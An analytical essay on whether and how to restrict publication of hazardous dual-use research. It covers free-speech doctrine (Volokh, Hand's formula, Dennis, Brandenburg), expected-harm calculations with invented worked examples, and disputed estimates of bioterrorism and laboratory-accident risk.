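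### From a case to a rule

A court cannot decide one case in isolation as easily as an editor can decide about one manuscript, because the reason the court gives will apply to other cases.

Volokh recommended testing any proposed rule about publishing information that helps criminals against a varied collection of cases. In one such case, an American court held that the publisher of *Hit Man*, a murder manual, could be liable for crimes that the book made easier. The principle that nobody has a right to publish what he knows will help criminals would explain that ruling, but it would also remove protection from an academic article about flaws in computer security, a newspaper story that names a website full of pirated films, and a leaflet that lists the shoppers who are ignoring a boycott.

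He was writing about what the state may punish under the First Amendment, the US Constitution's protection of free speech. He left aside what an individual author ought to do, and noted that a person may have a right to publish something and still be wrong to do so. An editor could therefore accept his whole proposal and still reject a manuscript. Conversely, McMahan would have the law forbid a few acts of torture that morality permits. Both worried about what officials would do with a more flexible rule.

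Volokh proposed that the Constitution should protect speech that helps people commit crimes, with three exceptions:

1. **Known criminals.** The speaker tells one person or a small group, knowing that they are likely to use the information for a crime. A retired burglar who explains an alarm system to a friend planning a break-in is an example.
2. **No lawful use.** The information has almost no use except in crime, even if the speaker publishes it to everyone. Other people's computer passwords are of this kind.
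3. **Extraordinary harm.** The information can cause harm on the order of a nuclear attack or a plague, even if it is also valuable for lawful purposes.

He was confident about known criminals and more tentative about the rest.

The original nerve gas recipe falls under the exception for information with no lawful use. If the case is changed so that doctors and parents can use the recipe, the government has to rely on extraordinary harm, by which Volokh meant tens of thousands of deaths in a single incident. A poisoner with a bucket would presumably not kill that many, so the government would have to let the inventor publish, even if some readers were sure to commit murder. Volokh accepted results like this. More than 17,000 people a year were dying by homicide in the United States at the time, and he regarded a slight increase in that number as something the country had to accept to have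 free speech.

Volokh objected to having judges balance the harm of each publication against its value, because balancing is only a metaphor. Scales can compare two different objects because gravity gives each a weight, but the law has no common measure for speech and harm. A judge told to balance will probably consult his feelings, which may depend on whether he likes the speaker's politics. The speaker also cannot tell in advance whether she will go to prison.

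Justice Antonin Scalia compared this kind of balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. The legal scholar William Stuntz replied that some lines are very short and some rocks are very heavy. Volokh conceded that this may be true at the extremes but maintained his objection for the cases in between. His exception for extraordinary harm fits that concession, since a plague is an extreme case.

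The objection is weaker for hazardous research than for political leaflets. With the nerve gas recipe, the harms on both sides are deaths, from poisoning and from accidents, so they can be compared, although nobody knows how many there would be. Volokh's worries about biased judges and uncertain speakers remain, and they are probably better reasons for preferring a rule.

### Severity without probability

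Volokh knew that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies the size of a harm by its probability, but he left probability out of the exception for extraordinary harm because he thought it too hard to estimate to be useful in practice. He would tentatively allow a ban on explaining how to build nuclear or biological weapons, and a court would not have to guess whether anyone would follow the explanation.

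A high threshold has advantages. A judge can tell a plague from a burglary, and a government cannot win its case merely by hiring an expert who offers an alarming estimate. The threshold also limits the damage if the exception turns out to be a mistake. Volokh expected some damage, because bans might hinder work on defences more than they hinder attackers, would require unusual trust in the government, and might spread over time to less dangerous subjects.

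Taken literally, though, a test of severity alone gives strange results. Suppose one publication is almost certain to lead to 500 deaths, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to 50,000. The expected number of deaths is about 500 for the first and 0.05 for the second. If both have lawful uses, the test lets the government ban the second but not the first, even though the first is expected to cause 10,000 times as many deaths. And if any route to a plague is enough, however unlikely, the exception covers much of microbiology, because such a route can be described for almost any discovery about infectious disease.

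Volokh's proposal does not go that far, because it applies only to speech that "substantially" helps people commit crimes. He thought that information helps criminals more if it is detailed, not obvious, and hard to get elsewhere. Each of these factors affects how much more likely the crime becomes once the information is out, so a judge who applies the word "substantially" is roughly estimating a probability. Volokh did so himself when he doubted that the hydrogen bomb article a court blocked in 1979 had endangered national security. A hydrogen bomb could do extreme harm, but he reasoned that only advanced countries have the industry to build one, and that their scientists could probably work out the design anyway.

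Severity probably works better as a necessary condition for considering a ban than as a sufficient reason for one. A legislature could also judge the probability of misuse once for a whole class of information, such as working weapon designs, and leave courts to decide only whether a given text belongs to the class. Judges would then not have to guess the probability in familiar cases. This would help less with something like the 2001 paper on a vaccine-resistant mousepox virus, which Volokh discussed because the same technique might work on smallpox. The paper was ordinary published science about a disease of mice. Publishing it alerted governments to a threat they needed to prepare for and, in Volokh's view, also made that threat worse.

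## Weighing expected harm against lost benefit

Unlike Volokh's exception for extraordinary harm, the test that writers on dual-use research usually apply includes probability. It is simple to state: restrict the information if the expected harm that this prevents is greater than the benefit that it gives up. In symbols, restrict if

ΔP × H > B

Here H is the size of the harm, B is the benefit lost, and ΔP is the counterfactual impact. H and B have to be in the same unit, such as lives, and cover the same period.

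Dividing both sides by H gives the break-even probability, B/H. If a paper would save 100 lives and the catastrophe would kill a million people, the break-even probability is 100 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.0001. An editor who accepts those two figures needs to know only whether publication raises the risk of catastrophe by more than one in 10,000.

The test combines the first four premises of the argument for restriction but leaves out the fifth, that the editor is the right person to weigh the expected harm against the lost benefit.

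### From danger to a decision

In 2008 the philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid suggested that one can "crudely" quantify the danger of a dual-use research programme by multiplying the probability of a bad outcome, "be it low, medium, or high", by how bad the outcome would be (quoted in Evans 2015, *Dual-use decision making*). The method is indeed crude, because nobody can multiply "medium" by a million deaths, and one reader may take "medium" to mean one in ten while another takes it to mean one in a thousand.

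Even with real numbers, danger in this sense is not by itself a reason to restrict anything, because it leaves out the research's benefits. David Resnik, whom Evans also quotes, described the common approach to publication as choosing the option with the best balance of benefits over risks. Jonathan Tucker proposed judging the risk of misuse by how accessible the technology is, how easy it is to misuse, how much harm it could do and how soon. Accessibility and ease of misuse both affect the probability of misuse, so Tucker's list fits the same calculation.

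The danger formula also leaves out what would happen if the information were withheld. To find out what withholding achieves, we have to divide its counterfactual impact into parts we could try to estimate separately.

### The parts of the counterfactual impact

Suppose we expect A serious attempts to cause the harm over some period. Each attempt succeeds with probability s₁ if the attackers have the information and s₀ if they do not. Restriction keeps the information from them for a fraction e of the period, until it leaks or someone rediscovers it.

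With open release, the expected number of successful attacks is A × s₁. With restriction, attempts succeed at the lower rate s₀ for the share e and at the higher rate s₁ for the rest. If attempts come at a steady rate, the difference between the two is

ΔP = A × (s₁ − s₀) × e

This is strictly a difference in the expected number of successful attacks, but when attacks are very unlikely, it nearly equals the difference in the probability that at least one happens.

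The following example is invented. A paper describes a discovery that could help someone cause an epidemic that kills 1,000,000 people. Open release would also lead to a treatment that saves 100 lives over the next ten years, and restricting the paper would mean losing all 100. The break-even probability is therefore 0.0001, as before. The two cases below differ only in how many attempts we expect.

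| | More attempts | Fewer attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected attempts in ten years** | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| **Chance of success with the information** | 5% | 5% |
| **Chance of success without it** | 3% | 3% |
| **Share of the period in which restriction works** | One half | One half |
| **Counterfactual impact** | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |
| **Expected deaths prevented by restriction** | 200 | 50 |
| **Lives lost by restriction** | 100 | 100 |
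| **Verdict** | Restrict | Release |

In the first case, the probability is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0002, or twice the break-even probability. In the second, it is 0.005 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.00005, or half the break-even probability.

An editor who forgot the counterfactual in the first case would multiply 0.02 attempts by a 5% chance of success and get 0.001, or 1,000 expected deaths, which is five times too many. Most of those deaths would happen even if she rejected the paper, because attackers have a 3% chance of success without it and will get its information halfway through the period anyway. She would still reach the right verdict in this case, but by luck. In the second case, the same mistake gives 250 expected deaths instead of 50, and she would restrict a paper she should release.

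The example also shows that a small change in the expected number of attempts can reverse the verdict. An expectation of 0.02 attempts in ten years means one attempt every 500 years, and 0.005 means one every 2,000 years. An editor could not tell which estimate is closer to the truth from a few decades without an attempt.

Release may increase the number of attempts as well as their chance of success, as al-Zawahiri's message about biological weapons suggests. If we expect 0.02 attempts while the information is public but only 0.01 while it is secret, the impact in the first case rises from 0.0002 to 0.00035. The paper may also help people defend themselves against the attack it makes easier. We can count the lives this saves as a smaller harm or as a larger benefit, but not as both.

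### Passing the test is not enough

A restriction can pass the test and still be the wrong choice if a milder one would do better. Suppose that in the first case the editor could send the paper only to vetted laboratories. Because one of them might leak it, this would prevent only 150 of the 200 expected deaths, but the treatment would arrive almost as quickly, so only 20 lives would be lost instead of 100. A full ban would save 100 lives on balance, and managed access would save 130. Both pass, but only under Resnik's version of the test, which compares all the options, would she have to choose managed access.

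Hammer (1988), in *Free Speech and the "Acid Bath"*, noticed the same gap in a formula that the American judge and legal economist Richard Posner proposed for deciding free speech cases. Under Posner's formula, a court would uphold a sweeping ban if it did more good than harm, even if a narrower ban would have done less harm.

Posner's formula includes two losses from a restriction, the value of the information withheld and the cost of legal error. The second arises because officials who set out to suppress dangerous speech will also suppress some that is harmless. If the office that withholds the paper in the first case also delays several useful papers by mistake, causing another 120 deaths, then restriction loses 220 lives to save 200. A government that sets up a permanent system of review has to account for such errors, though an editor making a single decision can perhaps ignore them.

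He also discounted future harm. At 3% a year, a harm 24 years away counts for about half as much as the same harm now. Whether or not lives should be discounted, it would be inconsistent to discount the harm from the epidemic but not the benefit of the treatment, which may take just as long to arrive.

### Learned Hand's formula

Posner built on a much older formula. In 1950 the American judge Learned Hand heard an appeal by leaders of the Communist Party, whom a jury had convicted of conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Supreme Court precedent allowed punishment for such speech only if it created a "clear and present danger". According to the encyclopedia article *Dennis v. United States*, prosecutors had offered no evidence that the defendants had created a present danger of revolution. Hand restated the test so that courts would ask whether "the gravity of the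 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified the interference with speech needed to avoid the danger.

Hammer writes this as B < P × L, where B is the cost of the restriction, P the probability that the speech will cause harm, and L the size of the harm. Hand had used a similar formula to decide a 1947 negligence case. Hammer's formula is the expected-harm test without an explicit term for how well the restriction works.

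In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions, and Chief Justice Fred Vinson adopted Hand's wording in an opinion that three other justices joined. Vinson conceded that the standard was not "a neat, mathematical formulary". He also rejected "success or probability of success" as the criterion, reasoning that even a doomed uprising would do enough damage for Congress to want to prevent it. This is odd because the standard he adopted discounts an evil by its improbability.

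That is true, but a failed uprising is a much smaller evil than a successful one. Vinson had called the government's survival "the ultimate value of any society", so his opinion comes close to combining the gravity of a successful revolution with the probability of a mere attempt. The same mistake is easy to make in biology. Multiplying the 0.02 expected attempts in the first case by a million deaths gives 20,000 deaths, 100 times the harm restriction would prevent.

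### What became of the formula

The U.S. Supreme Court soon stopped using Hand's formula as a test of political advocacy. In 1957 it overturned other convictions under the same statute because the trial judge had let the jury convict for advocacy alone. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a case about a Ku Klux Klan leader's speech, it held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. The Court did not overrule *Dennis* but reinterpreted it as consistent with this rule. Justice William O. Douglas, who had dissented in 1951, criticized the earlier cases more bluntly, writing that the threats in them had been "often loud but always puny" and that nervous judges had made them serious.

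The formula reappeared in 1976, when the Court considered an order that barred newspapers from publishing material that might prejudice a murder trial. *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, a Congressional Research Service text reprinted by the CECC, explains that Chief Justice Warren Burger used Hand's wording and then considered how much press coverage there was, whether other measures would reduce the harm, and how well the order would work. He concluded that the lower courts had hardly considered the alternatives and that the order probably would not protect the defendant. All the justices agreed to set it aside. Burger's last two questions are close to a test of counterfactual impact, which Hand's wording mentioned only indirectly.

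Since the formula has such obvious appeal, it is surprising that the Court abandoned it in most free speech cases. Sunstein (2019), in *Does the Clear and Present Danger Test Survive Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, considered three explanations:

- **Numbers are hard to find.** He thought this a serious problem but not a decisive one, because judges can still compare costs and benefits informally.
- **Officials are biased.** This is more plausible, although better institutions might reduce the bias.
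- **The stricter rule costs little.** The speech that it protected has not turned out to do much harm.

Sunstein preferred the last explanation, that refusing to weigh costs and benefits in each case is itself justified on cost-benefit grounds. He thought this was probably right for the United States from 1960 to 2001, but was less sure about later speech that recruits terrorists.

That argument is much harder to make about weapon designs and viruses. Decades of speeches by extremists give some idea of how much harm such speeches do. But if publishing a certain kind of result carries a one-in-5,000 chance of an epidemic, we should expect decades to pass without one.

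*Brandenburg* also concerned advocacy of lawbreaking, which a virology paper does not contain, so it is unclear whether the imminence rule applies to hazardous information at all. The 1979 case against *The Progressive* might have clarified this, but the court lifted its order after the same information appeared elsewhere, and no appeals court ruled on it.

In a 2026 essay introduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, Ronald Krotoszynski argues for making it even harder for the government to punish speech. He says *Dennis* is the only one of the Court's speech-crime cases in which the speech neither caused serious harm nor had an obvious potential to cause it. He would require the government to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the speech caused harm or was highly likely to. A rise of 0.0002 in the chance of an epidemic could not meet that standard, however many people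 the epidemic would kill. The standard may be right for sending people to prison, but it would be a strange one for an editor to use when deciding whether to ask for a table to be removed.

### Benefits that are hard to count

The example assumed that everyone knew the paper would save 100 lives. In practice, the benefit of research is often the least certain number in the calculation. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, argue that nobody can measure the value of research when a decision about it has to be made. Both are microbiologists who served nine years on the US government's biosecurity advisory board.

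Imperiale and Casadevall discuss a 2013 paper that reported a new botulinum toxin, which existing antidotes apparently could not neutralise. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published it without the toxin's genetic sequence and promised to keep the sequence confidential until an antidote was available. Later work showed that the existing antidotes did neutralise the toxin. Imperiale and Casadevall consider the decision responsible given what the editors knew, but point out that it stopped other scientists from checking the finding or starting work on countermeasures. An editor weighing the benefits of publication in 2013 might have counted a future antidote, but would have been less likely to count the chance that other scientists would show the toxin to be less dangerous than feared.

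Benefits like these are also spread across many people. A result may save a few lives in each of twenty countries ten years later, and the patients will not know which paper helped them. Posner observed that when most of the benefit goes to other people, an author has little reason to fight for publication, and even a mild restriction may persuade her to work on something else. Imperiale and Casadevall cite survey evidence that young scientists may be avoiding the controversial areas of virology. Any discoveries those scientists would have made are part of the benefit lost to restriction, but they do not appear in any manuscript that an editor could read.

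Hammer was fairly sympathetic to economic reasoning about speech, but he thought it helped judges only to identify the relevant factors, not to weigh them. He remarked that telling a judge to "restrict when the benefits exceed the costs" is little different from telling the judge to decide correctly.

That seems slightly too harsh, because the test can be run backwards. In the first case, restriction would prevent 200 expected deaths, so the editor can ask virologists whether the paper might plausibly save more than 200 lives in ten years. Some of them may be able to answer even if none would give a figure. Refusing to value the benefit because it is uncertain in effect values it at zero, and the test makes it harder for an editor to do that.

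### Rights and totals

Other critics object to adding up the lives at all. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a government may not limit free speech merely because doing so would improve the general welfare, since a right that could always be overridden on those grounds would hardly be a right. As Hammer recounts, Dworkin allowed limits on a right to protect other people's competing rights, but only if each of those people could demand that protection as an individual, whether or not a majority agreed.

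Restriction in the first case does not easily satisfy this condition, even though a right not to be killed in an epidemic seems as individual as any. Restriction prevents 200 expected deaths in a world of about eight billion people. If the risk falls equally on everyone, it lowers each person's chance of dying by about one in 40 million over ten years. People accept larger risks than that when they let their neighbours drive, and few would say they have a right to protection from those risks. The case for restriction depends on adding up very small reductions in risk for a very large number of people, and Dworkin distrusted that kind of reasoning.

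Someone who takes rights seriously can still use the test, for example by requiring the expected harm to be at least ten times the lost benefit before a government may interfere. The break-even probability would then be 0.001 instead of 0.0001, and the government would have to allow publication in both cases. The number ten is arbitrary, but some such margin probably describes what most people believe about free speech better than either a simple comparison of totals or an absolute ban on comparing them.

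The objection has less force against private decisions, because Dworkin was describing what a government owes its citizens. An author who decides not to publish her own paper violates nobody's right to speak, and an editor who turns it down leaves her free to send it elsewhere.

### When the harm is enormous

Multiplying probability by harm causes problems when the harm has no obvious upper limit. If the epidemic might kill all eight billion people, and the paper would still save 100 lives, the break-even probability falls to one in 80 million. A risk that small is hard to rule out. Anyone who can describe a way the paper could lead to extinction could then get almost any paper suppressed with little evidence that this will happen. Vinson's opinion in *Dennis* had a similar weakness, since he reasoned that a society that cannot protect itself from armed attack cannot protect any lesser value.

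Part of the answer is to count far-fetched benefits as well as far-fetched harms. If the same paper has a one-in-50-million chance of preventing a natural pandemic that would kill everyone, this adds 160 expected lives saved to its benefit. Such benefits do not always cancel the harms, but an editor who counts only the harms will restrict far too much.

Another approach is to ignore risks below a certain probability. Masur (2007) argues in *Probability Thresholds* that the Supreme Court does this when free speech conflicts with national security, although many scholars and lower courts assumed that it weighed costs against benefits. He defends the practice because courts would otherwise overestimate the threat. The government, which wants to censor, has most of the information, and judges, like other people, exaggerate dangers that are vivid but very unlikely.

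If the estimates are sound, a threshold can allow publications whose expected harm exceeds their benefit. A court that ignored any risk below one in a thousand would allow publication in the first case, where the impact is 0.0002. Publishing 1,000 such papers, each with its own separate risk, would save 100,000 lives and lead to 200,000 expected deaths, even though every paper fell below the threshold. Masur's argument therefore works best as a correction for bad estimates. It does not show that very small risks are unimportant, and a threshold that suits judges who hear only from the government may be wrong for a panel of independent experts.

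### Who holds the information, and where

Evans objects instead that multiplying a probability by a harm leaves out the people and institutions that turn research into something useful or harmful. His example is two studies from 2011 that altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread between ferrets. Supporters said the work would help produce vaccines. But a vaccine also needs manufacturers, regulators, clinics and patients who trust them, and if any of these is missing, the research may save nobody. Evans calls such dependence on other people's work "relational".

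Security, by contrast, is partly "positional", meaning that one person's safety depends on someone else being unable to do harm. Terrorists do not usually cooperate with the scientists whose work they use. Evans describes them as parasitic on research, so the aim is to cut them off from it. State weapons programmes, however, involve cooperation. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme was as much a joint effort as any vaccination campaign, with its own laboratories, factories and intelligence support.

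The formula can account for much of this if we stop using averages. Suppose that half of the 0.02 expected attempts in the first case come from a well-equipped group, whose chance of success rises from 6% to 10% with the paper, and half from amateurs who will fail with or without it. The averages are still 3% and 5%, and the impact is still 0.0002, but all of it comes from the well-equipped group. Removing the paper from public websites while leaving it in specialist libraries would keep it only from the amateurs, so it would prevent no deaths.

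The benefit can be divided in the same way. Perhaps the treatment would save 800 lives if a company made it, a regulator approved it and clinics distributed it, and each step has an even chance. The expected benefit is then one eighth of 800, which is the 100 lives in the example. If a health ministry guaranteed distribution, the expected benefit would double to 200, and the arguments for restricting and releasing the paper would balance exactly.

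Evans accepts that, with enough information about each step, one could calculate the expected value of every path from a discovery to its use. He doubts that anyone can do this well in practice, partly because people overvalue what is close to them, including a scientist's enjoyment of her own research. But he presents his account as a supplement to the usual reasoning. His main practical point is that publication is only one place to intervene. Governments could also build security into how they fund science, or spend more on disease surveillance and forensics.

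Better screening of DNA orders can change the answer. Suppose that, in the first case, it stopped three out of four attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The chance of success would fall to 1.25% with the paper and 0.75% without it. Withholding the paper would then prevent only 50 expected deaths, so the editor should publish. Screening alone would prevent 750 of the 1,000 deaths expected under open release, compared with 200 for withholding alone, and patients would still get the treatment.

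## How likely misuse is, and how far the estimates diverge

The verdict on the invented epidemic paper depended on how often people would attempt an attack, a figure nobody can look up. Researchers have tried to estimate the risk of misuse by counting past attacks, multiplying the probabilities of the steps an attack requires, and asking experts. Well-qualified people have given estimates that differ by a factor of hundreds. In a related dispute over laboratory accidents, two sides started from the same records and reached estimates that differed by a factor of about 40 million.

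### Counting past attacks

The simplest method is to count past attempts at mass-casualty attacks with biological or chemical agents and assume that the future will resemble the past, but there have been few such attempts. Besides al-Qaeda's anthrax programme and the Japanese cult's nerve gas, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) mentions the weapons programme that Rhodesia used to kill hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s, the anthrax letters of 2001, and a jihadist who made the poison ricin to put into a small explosive.

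The base rate depends on which of these cases are similar enough to count together. Rhodesia's programme had government backing, and the cult spent about $60 million on its weapons. If the editor is worried about a few people starting an epidemic, she has no cases to count, because no small group is known to have done it. She could count all the attacks and guess what fraction of future ones would cause epidemics, but her answer would depend mostly on that guess.

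A statistical rule of thumb is that after n years without an event, the annual risk could plausibly be as high as 3/n. Fifty years without a deliberate epidemic are therefore compatible with any annual risk up to 6%. If one analyst puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, the chance of fifty years without such an epidemic is about 61% on the first estimate and about 95% on the second. Someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about three to two.

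A long list of failed attempts would be more informative. If thousands of groups had tried to start an epidemic and failed, we could conclude that it is very hard. If only two have tried and failed, we can conclude much less, because two attempts with even odds of success would both fail a quarter of the time. We may not know how many have tried. Gronvall (2017), in *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*, considers it highly likely that some members of the treaty banning biological weapons have offensive programmes today, as the Soviet Union did.

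Unlike asteroids or earthquakes, attackers also adapt. A group that reads about the cult's harmless anthrax strain will presumably check its own. If governments make one method difficult, attackers may choose another, and past failures are then little guide to the new one. Attacks may also have been rare partly because of existing secrecy and policing, in which case their rarity doesn't justify relaxing either.

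Finally, the historical record reflects older technology. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technical limits, and argues that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argues that although AI can help someone plan a biological attack, it also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so it has not yet done much to change which one an attacker would choose.

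Both explanations are consistent with how few biological attacks there have been, but they lead to different forecasts. If biological weapons became easier to make, attempts could rise suddenly if would-be attackers have lacked only the ability, but might change little if they simply prefer bombs. Second Thoughts allows that automated laboratories or new kinds of attackers could change that preference, and a count of past attacks cannot show when this will happen.

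### Multiplying the steps

A step-by-step model divides an attack into stages and estimates the probability of each. Someone has to want to cause mass harm, acquire the skill and materials, avoid arrest, and carry out the attack. If each of these four stages has a one-in-ten chance once the earlier ones are complete, the chance of completing all four is one in 10,000.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020) used a chain of this kind in *Who Should We Fear More* to compare the danger from the many people with few resources with that from the few groups with many. They assumed that a handful of actors have far more power than everyone else, and that an actor's chance of completing each step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve. In their model, the most likely culprit is usually a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, however, weak actors can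 quickly become the more likely source of an attack.

Suppose 1,000 amateurs each have a 10% chance of completing each step of an attack, and one well-equipped group has an 80% chance. If the attack takes five steps and everyone tries, we should expect 0.01 successes from all the amateurs together and 0.33 from the group. If it takes only two steps, we should expect 10 successes from the amateurs and 0.64 from the group. A publication that lets attackers skip steps therefore raises the total risk, and it can also shift most of that risk from a group that an intelligence agency might be watching to a large number of unknown amateurs.

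Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance organisation, built a numerical model of attacks by individuals and groups of up to five people. He estimated how many people have various levels of scientific training, what share of them could make a virus, and what share of those the authorities would stop. He then estimated how many of the rest would try in a given year, how often an attempt would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed his work and gave their own estimates.

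| | Annual chance of an epidemic at present | Annual chance with much better AI help |
|---|---|---|
| **Righetti** | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| **Reviewers** | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

The brackets give 90% ranges. The second column assumes that AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, that it also helps with planning, and that nobody adds new safeguards. The central estimates are close together, but the top of Righetti's range for the present is already 70 times the bottom.

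The rate of intent is the hardest number to defend. Righetti assumed that in any year about 0.3 in a million capable people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try to make a virus, and about 0.03 in a million capable people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering. No survey could confirm rates that low. Gronvall argues more generally that it is hard to predict how someone will misuse a piece of knowledge "without extraordinary insight into the minds and plans of nefarious actors". If the true rates of intent were ten times higher, the estimated risk would also be ten times higher, however good the evidence on laboratory skills.

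Multiplying probabilities can also mislead even when every number is right. Suppose that half of all groups succeed at each of three steps. Multiplying gives a 12.5% chance of completing all three, but if the same competent half succeeds at every step, the chance is 50%. Multiplying separate averages can also give too high an estimate, for instance if the people most eager to cause harm are mostly those least able to.

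Step-by-step models also leave out any route their builders did not think of. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the approach to nuclear and aerospace engineering, particularly a 1975 study of reactor safety. The approach works well for reactors because engineers can list most of the ways one might fail. AI systems operate in much more open-ended settings, and an attacker may choose a route because nobody is guarding it. Righetti suggested treating his figures as a lower bound on the total biological risk from future AI, since they exclude states and larger groups. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on how to model AI risks, although the European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models calls for "state of the art" methods.

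Some estimates of misuse are derived from estimates of a different risk. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* began with a consultancy's estimate that American research on potential pandemic agents had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of causing a pandemic by accident. The paper doubled this figure to include misuse, because the consultancy had judged misuse to be about as serious as accidents. It then multiplied by four, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States, and arrived at a worldwide risk of 0.016% to 0.8% per year. The half of this total attributed to misuse repeats the estimate for accidents.

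### The influenza experiments

Scientists have disagreed enormously about how likely laboratory accidents are, as well as attacks. Accidents should be easier to estimate, because laboratories keep records of them and nobody plans them. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, suggested much the same about the risks of creating especially dangerous viruses.

The dispute was over experiments that make bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby called for a halt to research that creates new potential pandemic viruses, in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had done one of the two 2011 ferret studies, replied with his own calculation in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission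 between Ferrets* (2015). He concluded that an infected worker at his laboratory would pass on the virus "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years".

Both sides began with reports that American laboratories sent to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, between 2004 and 2010. Four people caught infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that such an infection would spread widely at 5% to 60%. Multiplying these rates gives a risk of about 0.01% to 0.12% per laboratory per year.

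Fouchier reduced these numbers in several steps, and Lipsitch and Inglesby answered most of those steps in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

| Input | Fouchier | Lipsitch and Inglesby |
|---|---|---|
| **Infections before extra precautions** | Under 0.014% a year for a laboratory with ten workers | At least 0.2% a year |
| **Better equipment and training** | Divide by 10 | Some allowance, but 10 is arbitrary |
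| **Vaccinating workers** | Divide by about 3 | Largely counted in the 0.2% already |
| **Antiviral drugs after exposure** | Divide by 5 | Largely counted in the 0.2% already |
| **Less virus shed by treated workers** | Divide by 100 | Divide by 5 to 8, if someone notices the infection in time |
| **Quarantine** | Divide by 100 | No data to support 100 |
| **Virus adapted to ferrets, not people** | Divide by 2 | A modest reduction at most |

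Fouchier's result is about 40 million times lower than the estimate he was criticising. Most of the difference comes from three round-number reductions, for better equipment and training, less shedding, and quarantine, which together divide the risk by 100,000. The remaining factor of 400 comes from his lower starting rate, the vaccine, the drugs and the adjustment for ferrets. He acknowledged that nobody had exact figures for how well individual safety measures worked, but he considered his choices conservative.

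His starting rate depended on none of the reported infections involving a virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby applied the rule of thumb for zero events, which also limits what we can learn from fifty years without a deliberate epidemic. By that rule, zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years are compatible with a true rate as high as 0.15%, not much lower than the 0.2% they had used. They also cited viral infections at high-containment laboratories in several other countries.

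The choice of denominator also mattered. Fouchier divided by the number of people permitted to enter a laboratory, some of whom may rarely have gone in. Lipsitch and Inglesby preferred records from one American research institute, where workers had three infections in 634,500 hours of high-containment work. That is a risk of about 1% per 2,000 hours, or roughly a full-time year, which is nearly 700 times Fouchier's starting figure of one infection in 70,000 worker-years.

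Another problem is that Fouchier multiplied the effects of his safeguards as if they would fail independently. Drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one infection in twenty goes unnoticed, quarantine cannot reduce the spread by more than a factor of 20, even if it works perfectly on the other nineteen. Lipsitch and Inglesby described three recent incidents in which CDC staff had moved dangerous material out of containment without realising what it was. In an accident like that, people could be exposed without a vaccine and without anyone knowing that they need treatment.

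Fouchier had a fair point that laboratories differ. His workers handled the virus through gloves in airtight cabinets, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that such precautions deserve some credit. He also noted that nobody had recorded an infection in a decade of similar transmission studies. But a decade in a few laboratories is too short a record to support an estimate anywhere near 33 billion years.

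Their disagreement about ferrets affects the benefits of the research as well as its risks. Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the experiments were supposed to reveal which natural viruses threaten people. If only a quarter of the altered viruses were dangerous to humans, the risk would fall by three quarters, but health officials who relied on the results would be responding to the wrong virus at least three times out of four.

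The estimates imply very different levels of risk. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts fourteen laboratories doing this kind of research in 2017. If each carried the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply, their combined risk would be roughly 0.14% to 1.7% a year. Natural influenza pandemics occur about once every thirty years, or 3.3% a year, so at the upper end the laboratories would raise the pandemic risk by about half. On Fouchier's estimate, the fourteen laboratories would take more than 2 billion years to produce one outbreak.

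These figures show how far apart careful estimates can be, even with counts of laboratories, working hours and infections. They don't measure misuse, and nobody has comparable counts of would-be attackers. Righetti cites a similar disagreement about nuclear terrorism, in which two scholars used similar models but reached vastly different conclusions.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

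A figure like once in 33 billion years invites a different kind of doubt. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated probability is really the probability of the event if the argument behind it is sound. Someone deciding what to do also has to allow for the chance that the argument is flawed. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

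P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. We think there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The overall chance of catastrophe is then about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

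The chance that the report has a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

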